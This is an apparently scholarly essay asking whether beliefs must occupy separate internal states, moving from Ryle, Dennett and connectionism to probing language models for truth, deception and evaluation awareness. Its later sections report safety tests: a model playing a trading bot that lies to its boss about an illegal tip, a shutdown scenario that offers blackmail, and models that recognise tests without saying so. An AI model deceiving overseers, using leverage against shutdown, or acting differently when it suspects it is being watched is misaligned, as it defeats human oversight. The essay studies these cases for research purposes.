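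The changes aren't evidence that a model's states lack locations. Researchers can locate a direction exactly and still find it useless for the task at hand, and a simple method can work although nobody knows why. The changes count most against the practical form of the location-first claim, that researchers must reverse-engineer a model before they can explain or control anything it does. For example, steering against evaluation awareness worked without a complete account of how the model recognises a test.

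Some researchers think the new policy goes too far. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that methods which look inside a model take extra work but must compete with methods that don't, so the work that survives will be whatever improves scores on the chosen task, not what produces understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that anyone can predict the practical value of the most important discoveries, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to foresee how their theories would change the world before inventing them. The work on modular addition fits that objection fairly well. Nobody needed a network to add numbers from 0 to 112, and a researcher who judged methods only by whether they improved the answers would have had no reason to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza.

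## Must a belief be a separate state inside the believer?

Philosophers disagree about whether a belief must be a separate state inside the believer, but even those who think so seldom think the state needs its own location. In everyday life, people use beliefs to explain behaviour without looking inside anyone. If a woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain, her belief might be an inner cause of what she does, or it might consist in a pattern of things she does and would do.

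### Thin ice

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle held that beliefs are dispositions. A skater who believes that the ice is thin tends to skate warily, warn others, agree with anyone who says it is thin, and imagine falling in. For Ryle, believing that the ice is thin is having tendencies like these. Similarly, he took brittleness to be the fact that a thing breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking. Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, quotes Ryle's claim that "to possess a dispositional property is not to be in a particular state". This view fits how we learn what other people believe, mostly from what they say and do.

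The standard objection, from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, is that no belief has a fixed set of effects on behaviour. A skater who believes the ice is thin won't warn a rival he hopes will fall in. Robert Stalnaker answered by defining belief and desire together. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes his definition, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. The silent skater still counts as believing that the ice is thin, because silence would get him what he wants if it were.

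Some beliefs never show in behaviour. A spy, for example, might hide one for life. Eric Schwitzgebel's 2002 version of the theory can account for the spy because it also counts dispositions to think and feel. The spy privately draws conclusions from the belief and would be surprised to find it false. Schwitzgebel also allows for people who have only some of the dispositions that go with a belief. A commuter who has read that a bridge is closed, and says so when asked, may still drive towards it every morning. On Schwitzgebel's view he is a borderline case, and there need not be a hidden fact that settles whether he really believes the bridge is closed.

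### Stripes in the noise

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can't tell what the speaker's sentences mean without knowing what he believes, and vice versa. Davidson proposed that the interpreter work out both at once by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings. If the speaker utters a sentence mostly when it is raining, the interpreter supposes that the sentence means "it is raining" and that the speaker believes it is. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what the speaker believes.

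Daniel Dennett held that any system is a believer if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as rational. This may seem to give beliefs to a thermometer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report Dennett's reply that attributing beliefs to a system must explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermometer doesn't qualify, because supposing that it has beliefs doesn't help us explain what it does.

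Critics complained that this makes beliefs a useful fiction. Dennett answered in "Real Patterns" (1991) with pictures of black and white stripes in which some of the dots had the wrong colour. Suppose a picture has 900 dots. Listing their colours one by one takes 900 bits. Someone who mentions the stripes has to add only which dots are wrong, and if a share p of them are wrong at random, the shortest code for this takes on average about

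900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

Specifying which dots are wrong takes 73 bits if 1 per cent of them are wrong, 422 at 10 per cent and 730 at 25 per cent. At 50 per cent it takes the full 900, so mentioning the stripes saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description that uses it is shorter than a list of all the dots, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern.

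Dennett thought beliefs are real in this sense. His example was a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. We could predict the computer's next move by applying the rule an enormous number of times. We could also ask what a good chess player would do, which takes a few seconds but sometimes gives the wrong answer. Dennett accepted that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there might be no further fact about which was right.

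### Sentences in the head

Jerry Fodor held that a person who believes that it is raining has an internal representation, rather like a sentence, which means that it is raining and plays the causal role of a belief. This view, representationalism, explains how a physical process can move between thoughts in ways that fit their meanings. A machine can infer "the train will be late" from "if there is snow, the train will be late" and "there is snow" by following rules about the shapes of the sentences. Fodor also argued that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John, as we would expect if people build both thoughts from the same parts.

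One difficulty is that people have too many beliefs to store each one separately. You probably believed that 4,817 is greater than 12 before you read this sentence, but you are unlikely to have stored a representation of it. Fodor required explicit representations only for thoughts that actually help produce other thoughts or behaviour. Other beliefs can be dispositions to work things out when needed.

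A representation can be separate from others without being stored in one place. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across many memory addresses, so that someone who read the whole memory would struggle to locate the sentence. Someone who knew the system could still delete that sentence and leave the others intact.

### Sixteen sentences in one network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) discuss the word processor as an objection in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, which argues that beliefs may not exist. They start from the common-sense view that beliefs are states with content that people can gain or lose one at a time, and that one belief can affect what a person does while others have no effect. Henry, for example, might wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice wants to send some emails and to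 talk to her research assistant, and believes that she can do both at her office. If she goes there, the reason might be either wish or both, and common sense assumes that there is usually a fact about which it was.

Traditional models of memory fit this picture. Ramsey and colleagues quote Fodor and Pylyshyn as saying that conventional computational architecture needs a distinct symbolic expression for each state of affairs it can represent. Their own network works differently, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each sentence as a string of 16 zeros and ones. "Dogs have fur", for instance, is 11000011 00001111, where the first half stands for dogs and the second for having fur. They trained the network on sixteen sentences about dogs, cats and fish, ten true and six false, until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false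 one. The network then correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", although it had not been trained on either.

If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 64 weights into the hidden units, 4 into the output unit and 5 biases (fixed amounts added to a unit's total). These 73 numbers together store all sixteen sentences. The codes for dogs, cats and fish all begin with 11, so the eight weights from the first two input units affect the network's output for every sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur, rather than some other stored sentence, played a causal role on a given occasion.

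They also trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from the first in many places, and they couldn't find any part of the difference that encoded the extra sentence. But two networks trained separately usually end up with different weights even when they learn the same things, so the comparison can't show what changes when a single system learns one more fact.

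Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if human memory works like this network, and the network isn't just the machinery underneath some more orderly system, then nothing in us matches the common-sense idea of a belief. They think beliefs would then turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things release. They admit that this is a judgement call, since astronomers who rejected Ptolemy's theory of the planets didn't conclude that there were no planets. William Lycan thought "belief" might turn out to refer to an inner state with only a few of the properties we expect. Ramsey and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, phlogiston would have turned out to be oxygen.

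A belief might be a pattern of activation in the network's hidden units. When the network receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take a set of four values that no other sentence produces. But the pattern lasts only as long as the input, whereas people who believe that kangaroos are marsupials still believe it when they are asleep. The belief might instead be a disposition to produce the pattern, which does last. Ramsey and colleagues object that such dispositions are inseparable from one another, so one can't act while another stays idle.

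### Two memories in two weights

Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel attack that last step in their reply, *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. They take the argument to depend on the idea that whenever the connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation those connections encode is active too, and they offer a counterexample.

A simpler example, invented here, uses another of Ramsey and colleagues' cases. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Suppose his memory consists of two weights. When he thinks about the hotel, the inputs are 1 and 1, and when he thinks about the train, they are 1 and −1. The strength of his suspicion is the weighted sum of the inputs.

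| Memories he has | Weights | Suspicion on thinking of the hotel | Suspicion on thinking of the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Hotel only | 1.5, 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Train only | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Both memories use both weights. Yet if Clouseau thinks only about the hotel, losing the train memory would leave his suspicion at 3, while losing the hotel memory would reduce it to 0. His suspicion therefore comes from the belief about the hotel, and the belief about the train has no effect. If he thinks about both, the inputs add up to 2 and 0, his suspicion is 4, and each belief contributes. He can also forget either one and keep the other, as Henry forgot about his keys.

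Someone might object that this example isn't distributed in the relevant sense, because the memories lie along different directions in the space of possible weights and are therefore separate. That may be so, but then Ramsey and colleagues need to show not only that beliefs share weights, but that no way of dividing the network would separate the beliefs. They concede that they can't rule out a hidden, functionally separate encoding, and say that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument.

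Network A may not separate its sentences as neatly as Clouseau's memory does, but it does keep them partly separate. The total that reaches each hidden unit is a bias plus one amount for the animal and another for the property. Only sentences about dogs switch on the seventh and eighth input units, so damage to the eight weights from those units can affect the network's six training sentences about dogs but none of the other ten. Some of the network's 73 numbers are therefore specific to dogs, though none is specific to the sentence "Dogs have fur".

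Other critics deny that common sense requires separate storage. Radu Bogdan argues that everyday talk of beliefs is a practice for sharing and using information about one another, and doesn't commit us to any particular design of the mind. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, compares connectionism with quantum physics, which doesn't vindicate our ordinary ideas about tables and chairs but doesn't show that there are no tables or chairs. Stich himself later argued, with Ian Ravenscroft, in *What is folk psychology?* (1994), that the expression "folk psychology" is ambiguous, which makes it harder to say what common sense is committed to.

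Alice is the difficult case for these critics. Often her behaviour will reveal her reason. If she goes straight to her assistant's room and leaves without touching her computer, she probably didn't come for the emails. But she might have behaved the same way for either reason, and common sense would still expect an answer about which one she acted on. Davidson made a similar point in 1963: a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not because of that reason. He took the "because" to be causal. Ramsey and colleagues therefore seem right that common sense expects beliefs to have separate effects, but in Clouseau's memory beliefs have separate effects without being stored separately.

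### Block's lookup machine

Even if beliefs can share all their parts, the inside of a system may still matter. Block argued this about intelligence rather than belief, claiming that a system can behave in the right way without being intelligent. He imagined programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly, and who store the list in a machine. When a judge types a first sentence, the machine picks at random a listed conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences, and so on. It can converse sensibly for an hour whatever the judge types, but Block says that it has the intelligence of a toaster, since any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

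Such a machine could never exist. With 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences to choose from and 100 sentences in an hour, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his opponents are defining intelligence, and that even a merely possible counterexample defeats a definition. This is a good reply to a definition, but it is weaker against someone who uses behaviour as evidence, because in the actual universe anything that can converse freely for an hour must use a more efficient method than looking up whole conversations. His opponents could add to the definition that an intelligent system must avoid such an explosion of possibilities, but Block points out that this concedes his point, since it is a condition on what happens inside the system.

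The machine is just as awkward for the view that behaviour alone settles what a system believes. It would correctly answer any question about where Paris is, but its list would contain the answer in an astronomical number of unconnected conversations. If a programmer changed the answer to Spain in one conversation, the others would stay the same. So nothing in the machine corresponds to a single belief that it uses on many occasions.

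The lookup machine lacks organisation, though it meets the standard of location almost perfectly, since every reply has its own place on the tape. Block doesn't require any particular inner structure, only that the behaviour not come from certain kinds of processing, such as the lookup machine's. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and behave just as we do, but whose minds process information very differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. Schwitzgebel can agree with Block about the machine, because it doesn't draw conclusions and, presumably, is never surprised. Block's argument therefore counts against theories that consider only outward behaviour, not against all theories that treat belief as a pattern of dispositions.

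### Ten names and ten predicates

In 1981 Gareth Evans described how someone might detect such connections without looking inside. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) sets out his example, a language whose ten names and ten predicates form 100 sentences, such as "John is bald" and "Harry is happy". A speaker who understands all of them might have 100 separate dispositions, one for each sentence, or 20 linked dispositions, one for each word, which combine whenever the words do. As long as nothing goes wrong, both kinds of speaker understand the same sentences.

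A learner with linked dispositions would learn differently from one with separate dispositions. Suppose a teacher explains the ten sentences about John and the ten about being bald, which makes 19 because "John is bald" is in both groups. The learner with linked dispositions has now met every word in a sentence that can be compared with others, and should understand the remaining 81 sentences without being taught. The learner with separate dispositions would have to be taught all 81.

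They would also forget differently. A speaker with linked dispositions who loses the name "John" loses ten sentences together. If a speaker with separate dispositions lost ten sentences at random, the chance that they would be all the sentences containing a particular word is about 1 in 870 billion, because only 20 of the roughly 17.3 trillion possible sets of ten meet that condition. An observer who saw this pattern could be fairly sure that the dispositions were linked without knowing where in the brain anything was stored.

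Martin Davies pointed out that the pattern can mislead. He imagined a speaker who stores the meanings of 100 sentences separately, in a grid of ten rows and ten columns, and whose memory cells depend on a supply of nutrients. If the supply to the row of sentences about John fails, the speaker loses all ten, though only the nutrient supply connects them. Davies therefore added a test of whether a correction to a word's meaning spreads to all ten sentences that contain it. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why a version of the nutrient story couldn't imitate this too. Perhaps one could, but a supply system that carried every change of meaning to the right sentences would have much of the organisation that Evans was looking for.

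Crispin Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning Be a Philosophical Project?*, says that on Evans's proposal a theory of meaning describes speakers' dispositions to form beliefs about sentences, not the contents of their beliefs. Evans denied that this tacit knowledge was belief. A rat that once fell ill from a food may avoid it, but its "belief" that the food is poisonous can do nothing else. A person with the same belief might avoid the food, keep it away from her family, or eat a little every day in the hope of becoming immune. A belief can serve any number of projects, whereas tacit knowledge of what a word means serves only speaking and understanding. The requirement for belief is again about how a state connects with others, and we can test for it by changing what someone wants and seeing whether the same information guides what they do.

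### Three beliefs about Princeton

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum think that a theory of belief should explain dispositions, however well linked they are. In "Against Dispositionalism" (2018), they argue that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that psychologists discover what those relations are by studying how people acquire, store and change beliefs.

One claim about how beliefs are acquired is that people accept what they read before they can reject it. In 1993 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave people crime reports with the false statements printed in red. Readers who also had to watch for certain digits recommended longer prison sentences when the false statements made the crime sound worse. They seem to have accepted the statements and been too busy to reject them. A claim about how beliefs are stored is that people keep them in fragments, which they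 don't always consult together. The philosopher David Lewis admitted he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Saying that Lewis was disposed to give inconsistent directions only describes his condition. If he had three representations that he never retrieved together, we can explain how the contradiction survived and predict that it would disappear once a question made him think of all three.

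A dispositionalist can accept all of this. The arrangement of molecules in a glass explains why it is brittle, but it doesn't follow that brittleness is an arrangement of molecules, since things made in other ways are brittle too. Schwitzgebel could likewise say that representations explain why people have the dispositions that make up their beliefs. He could add that Block's Martians might neither accept what they read before rejecting it nor keep their beliefs in fragments. If those generalisations define belief, such Martians have no beliefs, even though they read our journals and disagree with us about them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could reply that a science of human belief needn't cover Martians, but then it is hard to see why that science should tell us what belief is in general.

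They have the stronger argument about people. Lewis's mistake is evidence that human beliefs can be active one at a time, which common sense assumes and a mere list of dispositions doesn't explain. But this evidence is about retrieval. Lewis's three beliefs were separate because he could use one without the others, and he could have done so whether they occupied three groups of cells or were spread over the same ones.

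## What would show that a language model believes something?

Evidence that a language model believes something could come from inside the model, from its behaviour, or from both. Researchers have mostly looked inside, partly because they can record every activation and partly because a model with a reason to lie would give misleading answers. They have found internal states that resemble beliefs in some respects, but they disagree about whether any model has beliefs.

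### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) proposed four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise them as follows.

The accuracy condition is that such representations should mostly be true, at least on subjects the model could be expected to know about, and that their truth should help explain the model's success. The coherence condition is that they should fit together, so a model that represents "Basel is on the Rhine" as true should represent "Basel is not on the Rhine" as false. The uniformity condition is that the same kind of representation should occur across subjects, from rivers to cookery. The use condition is that the model should rely on the representation to produce its output, for example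 when someone asks whether they could travel from Basel to Cologne by boat.

These conditions fit the view that a belief is an internal representation with the right causal role. None of them requires a belief to be stored in its own separate part of the model.

### The search for a truth direction

If a model represents some statements as true and others as false, a probe might find the difference in its activations. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and tested them on a subject left out of the training. The probes were right 71 to 83 per cent of the time on average, depending on the language model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

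Levinstein and Herrmann then tested such probes on statements containing "not". A probe trained on plain statements did not work on negated ones, so it couldn't have been detecting truth in general.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had more success with a simpler kind of probe. They argued that large enough models represent truth along a single direction in their activations, and that a probe trained on one set of statements can work on quite different ones. They also found that shifting the activations for a false statement along this direction tended to make the model treat the statement as true, and that shifting the activations for a true statement the opposite way made the model treat it as false.

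Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained the trouble with negation by finding two directions instead of one. In their account, the activations for a statement are roughly

h = m + t g + t q s

Here m is an average, g is a general truth direction and s is a second direction that depends on negation. The number t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and q is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a statement's position changes by 1 along g and by 2 along s. A probe trained only on plain statements will rely on both directions, and more heavily on s, because s separates those statements better. If it adds the position along g to twice the position along s, it gives these scores:

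| Statement | Position along g | Position along s | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The probe classifies both plain statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly, but a probe that used only g would classify all four correctly. Bürger and colleagues built a detector based on this idea and reported about 94 per cent accuracy both on factual statements and on lies told in more realistic settings.

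Friedman and Duede think a second truth direction would make a model's representations unlike our beliefs, since it would be odd for us to have a way of representing truth that we rarely or never used. But the table suggests how a model might use it. Position along s is positive for both statements about France and negative for both about Japan, so it shows whether the statement would be true without the "not". A reader has to work that out to judge the negated statement, and a model may have to as well.

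A better objection is that the probe may have found some other property that nearly always accompanies truth, such as being widely believed. Researchers can check whether the probe is tracking popular belief by testing it on common misconceptions, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. It is harder to rule out that the probe is tracking what experts believe, because researchers get their labels from experts.

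The work on truth directions gives fairly good evidence of accuracy and uniformity, and the experiments on negation have improved the evidence of coherence. The evidence of use is weaker. Marks and Tegmark's interventions changed the model's verdicts on statements, but a belief should affect much more than verdicts. If an experimenter made a model represent "Basel is on the Rhine" as false, the model should also stop suggesting the boat to Cologne. Wang and Veitch also found that the attention heads that best distinguished truth from falsehood had little special influence on whether the model answered truthfully. Friedman and Duede report that there is still no consensus.

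### An Othello board and a missing goal

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, distinguish whether a model represents the world from whether it is disposed to act in the ways that beliefs and desires require. They take five conditions on representation from different philosophical theories. An internal state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and result from selection. They argue that language models meet all five. For selection they point to training, and for structure they cite studies of how models represent colours and directions.

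Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play Othello, a board game with black and white discs. They trained it only on lists of moves, such as F5 D6 C3, without giving it the rules or describing the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, or about one wrong square per board. There are far too many possible games for the model to have memorised them, so Goldstein and Levinstein take these results as evidence that it keeps track of the board.

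Those probes were non-linear. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked well if they were trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". The model predicts moves for both players in turn, so a direction that means "belongs to the player about to move" gives a black disc a high value on black's turns and a low value on white's. Over a whole game these values cancel out, and a linear probe for "black" detects little. Friedman and Duede take this as a warning that researchers may look for their own concepts and miss the ones the model uses.

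Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, explains why carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the printer's ink. Walkers use the map to find streets, not to learn about ink, so for them it represents only the streets. Yetman requires that a representation play a part in the mechanism that produces a system's behaviour, but leaves open whether a language model's representations amount to beliefs.

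Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence weaker when they turn to action. Nearly every theory of belief requires some disposition to act, and they ask whether a chatbot's output is stable enough to be best explained by goals. If a chatbot tells a user to take an umbrella, but to leave it at home when the user rewords the question, it is hard to say that the chatbot believes it will rain and wants the user to stay dry. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they can follow plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein call the data inconclusive.

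### Chalmers's log of thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should identify a model's propositional attitudes, which combine a proposition with an attitude such as belief, desire or intention. Finding the active concepts doesn't identify the proposition, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers who know the proposition still need to identify the attitude. A model that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened, be working out what would follow from one, or want to cause one.

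His central challenge is what he calls thought logging, which means building a system that records a model's most relevant attitudes over time. Each entry would have to give at least a time, an attitude and a proposition. Part of a log for a model that is helping someone catch a train might look like this (the example is invented):

| Token | Attitude | Proposition |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Judgement | The train leaves at 9:10 |
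| 40 | Goal | The user catches the train |
| 55 | Credence of 0.7 | The road to the station is clear |
| 62 | Supposition | The user leaves home at 8:30 |

A credence is a degree of belief, so the third entry means that the model thinks the road is 70 per cent likely to be clear.

Chalmers also distinguishes currently active attitudes, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing attitudes, which it would encode in its weights. If a model is discussing train times, its belief that Paris is the capital of France might be present only in its weights. A log made from activations would then omit that belief until it became active.

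This account specifies what kind of thing encodes an attitude, but it doesn't require each attitude to have its own part. Chalmers was partly inspired by David Lewis, who asked how we could use all the physical facts about a man called Karl to work out what he believes, desires and means. Davidson allowed his interpreter only the facts about behaviour, but Lewis's interpreter can also use facts about Karl's whole brain, without finding a separate place for each belief. Chalmers also wants to count map-like representations as attitudes in a broad sense. A map that places Lyon south of Paris and Marseille south of Lyon also places Marseille south of Paris, without an extra mark for that fact.

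Chalmers uses a broad sense of "represents" and "goal", in which a thermostat represents the temperature and has the goal of reaching 70 degrees, because he wants to avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds. A log of such states could help predict what a model will do, but it wouldn't settle whether the model believes anything in the ordinary sense.

### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede's main objection to probes is that they can't show whether a model believes a statement or merely accepts it. In the distinction the philosopher Michael Bratman drew in 1992, accepting a statement means taking it for granted when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. Acceptance also depends on what is at stake. A cook who believes that a sauce contains no nuts may take this for granted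 when she eats it herself, but not when she serves it to a guest with a life-threatening nut allergy. Her belief is the same both times, since she has no new evidence about the sauce.

Like beliefs, accepted statements influence what a person or a model does, can concern any subject, and have to fit together to some extent. The same internal state could therefore meet the usual conditions for both belief and acceptance. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the evidence and the stakes and seeing what varies. Probing experiments typically show a model a list of statements with no stakes. Friedman and Duede say that working out how to build a suitable dataset would be a research task in itself.

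They are right about the existing experiments, but a probe could help with the one they want. Suppose a model tells most people that the sauce is safe but tells the guest with the allergy to avoid it. A probe might put the chance that the sauce is free of nuts at 95 per cent in both conversations, which would suggest a stable belief combined with caution. Or the figure might fall to 40 per cent for the guest, although nobody had said anything new about the sauce, which would suggest acceptance. The model gives the same advice either way, so the probe would provide evidence that the advice alone doesn't.

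Some philosophers would resist even this test, because they think beliefs themselves vary with context. The standard example is David Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton, which he never used together. If a model's beliefs are fragmented in the same way, a change from one conversation to another doesn't show that it has no beliefs.

Friedman and Duede propose to put behaviour first, as Krakauer and colleagues did for neuroscience, by testing models in many settings and using internal tools alongside these tests. They go further when they discuss desire. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the claim that language models have desires, using a list of features that desires typically have. For example, someone who wants something tends to act in ways they think will bring it about and to notice information relevant to it. A researcher could check for some of these features by giving a model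 choices and watching what it does. If behaviour matters as much as Friedman and Duede expect, even perfect access to a model's insides might be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out whether it has desires.

That conclusion is Friedman and Duede's, and it is conditional. Cappelen and Dever's approach is more direct. They argue, according to Goldstein and Levinstein, that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. The "not sufficient" half of Friedman and Duede's conclusion seems right. An engineer might find a state that represents "the user catches the train", but whether it is a goal depends on what it leads the model to do when the train is late or the user changes her mind. The "not necessary" half depends on how far we can trust behaviour.

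### When Gemini believes it is Qwen

Behaviour can mislead us in at least two ways. Systems that work quite differently may behave alike, as Block's lookup machine shows, and a system may choose its behaviour to deceive us.

Testing a model in many settings is a good way in practice to rule out the lookup machine, which would need a stored reply for every setting. It works less well against deliberate deception, because a model that could recognise tests might behave well in all of them, however varied. The variety helps only if the model mistakes some of the tests for real use.

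This is why some safety researchers want a deception detector that works without evidence from behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can yet check whether such a detector works, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Earlier in 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues had reported probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. In one of their tests, a model plays a trading bot that acts on an illegal tip and may then lie about it to its boss. If the model thinks it is writing fiction, it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and the label "deceptive" is wrong.

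Smith and colleagues showed how hard it can be to establish what a model believes. They told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and it was very hard to make it stop without strong evidence or tricks like those used to get round a model's safeguards. They did not see the same effect when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. In another test, Gemini played a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. When they told it that it could stop playing a role and asked about itself, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues suggest that the Qwen instruction had changed what the model believed, which would make its claim to be Qwen a mistake rather than a lie.

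People usually infer what someone believes from what they do and what they want. If a dog takes food from the table only when its owner leaves the room, we can infer that it probably believes nobody is watching, because we know it wants the food. With a language model, we are unsure about the goals as well as the beliefs. If the model only converses, we also can't check what it says against its other actions. Smith and colleagues think that models which write and run software may give clearer evidence, since they can take actions that contradict their claims.

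Better labels would not solve every problem. Eleni Angelou and Smith argued earlier in 2025 that a model's intentions may not correspond in any simple way to the steps of its computation. Smith and colleagues add that deception might be tacit, like the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early. A probe trained on lies about money might then miss a lie about a safety test, because the two lies would share no internal step.

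They present this as a possibility to investigate. They note that current models have to write out their reasoning to carry out complicated deceptions, so those deceptions share a feature that a monitor can read. Their view of belief is close to Dennett's, so they think an explicit representation might be sufficient for belief but isn't necessary. A model could therefore have a belief that no probe can find, and a probe that does find one provides only one kind of evidence for it.

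### A weather reporter that can't be trained to be honest for certain

If a model has beliefs, developers might hope to train it to report them by rewarding correct answers, but they can't check every answer. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study this problem with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. It can also answer questions about sunshine, which the reports don't cover. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers never observe it, so no arrow runs directly from sunshine to the reward.

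Suppose the system also receives camera pictures that the developers can't interpret. An honest system would say whether it believes the sun is shining. A different system would say whatever the developers would conclude from the reports. During training, the developers always draw the right conclusion, so both systems give the same answers and earn the same rewards. But if somebody leaves a heater beside the thermometer one night, the developers would conclude that the sun is shining. The second system would then say that it is, although it can tell from the pictures that it is dark.

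Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. They assume that the feedback can depend only on what the developers observe. Their proof applies to "robustly capable" systems, which choose the best available policy after any change in their environment, and to training methods that do not favour one such system over another.

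The theorem doesn't describe real models exactly, because they fall well short of that ideal. It also shows only that training might produce the second system, not that it probably will. Honest answers may be easier for a network to learn than predictions of what its developers would think. The developers could test for the problem by deliberately putting a heater beside a thermometer, but they can't do this in the worrying cases, where they don't know the right answer.

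The theorem is still a good reason to want internal evidence. It doesn't rule out methods that choose between systems by what happens inside them, and the systems in the heater example differ internally, in the steps between the camera input and the system's output. But the theorem can't help us decide whether a model has beliefs, because Friedl and colleagues assume that it does and represent those beliefs as a causal model of the world.

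### Putting an activation into words

A probe tests for one property, which a researcher has to choose in advance, but a log of the kind Chalmers wants would need to record attitudes that nobody had thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that comes closer to such a log. It turns the activations at one token and one layer into a few short paragraphs of English.

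The method uses two further language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the list of activations, h, and writes a description, z. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and tries to produce the original list. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* calls this a round trip. The error is

‖h − R(z)‖²

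where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors. A good description therefore has to contain information about the activations, but nothing in the error requires it to be true or even readable.

Without preparation, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the researchers first had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and write down what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these summaries before starting the main loop, and added a penalty that helped keep the descriptions readable. Their score was the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captured. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 1 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.3, the score is 0.7. Training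 on the summaries alone gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, the model decided against blackmail and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but the verbaliser's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

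To measure this more systematically, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had a grader check the description of each token. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description referred to a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions met this criterion, and both were about designing tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts met it, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. This is relevant to the worry that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

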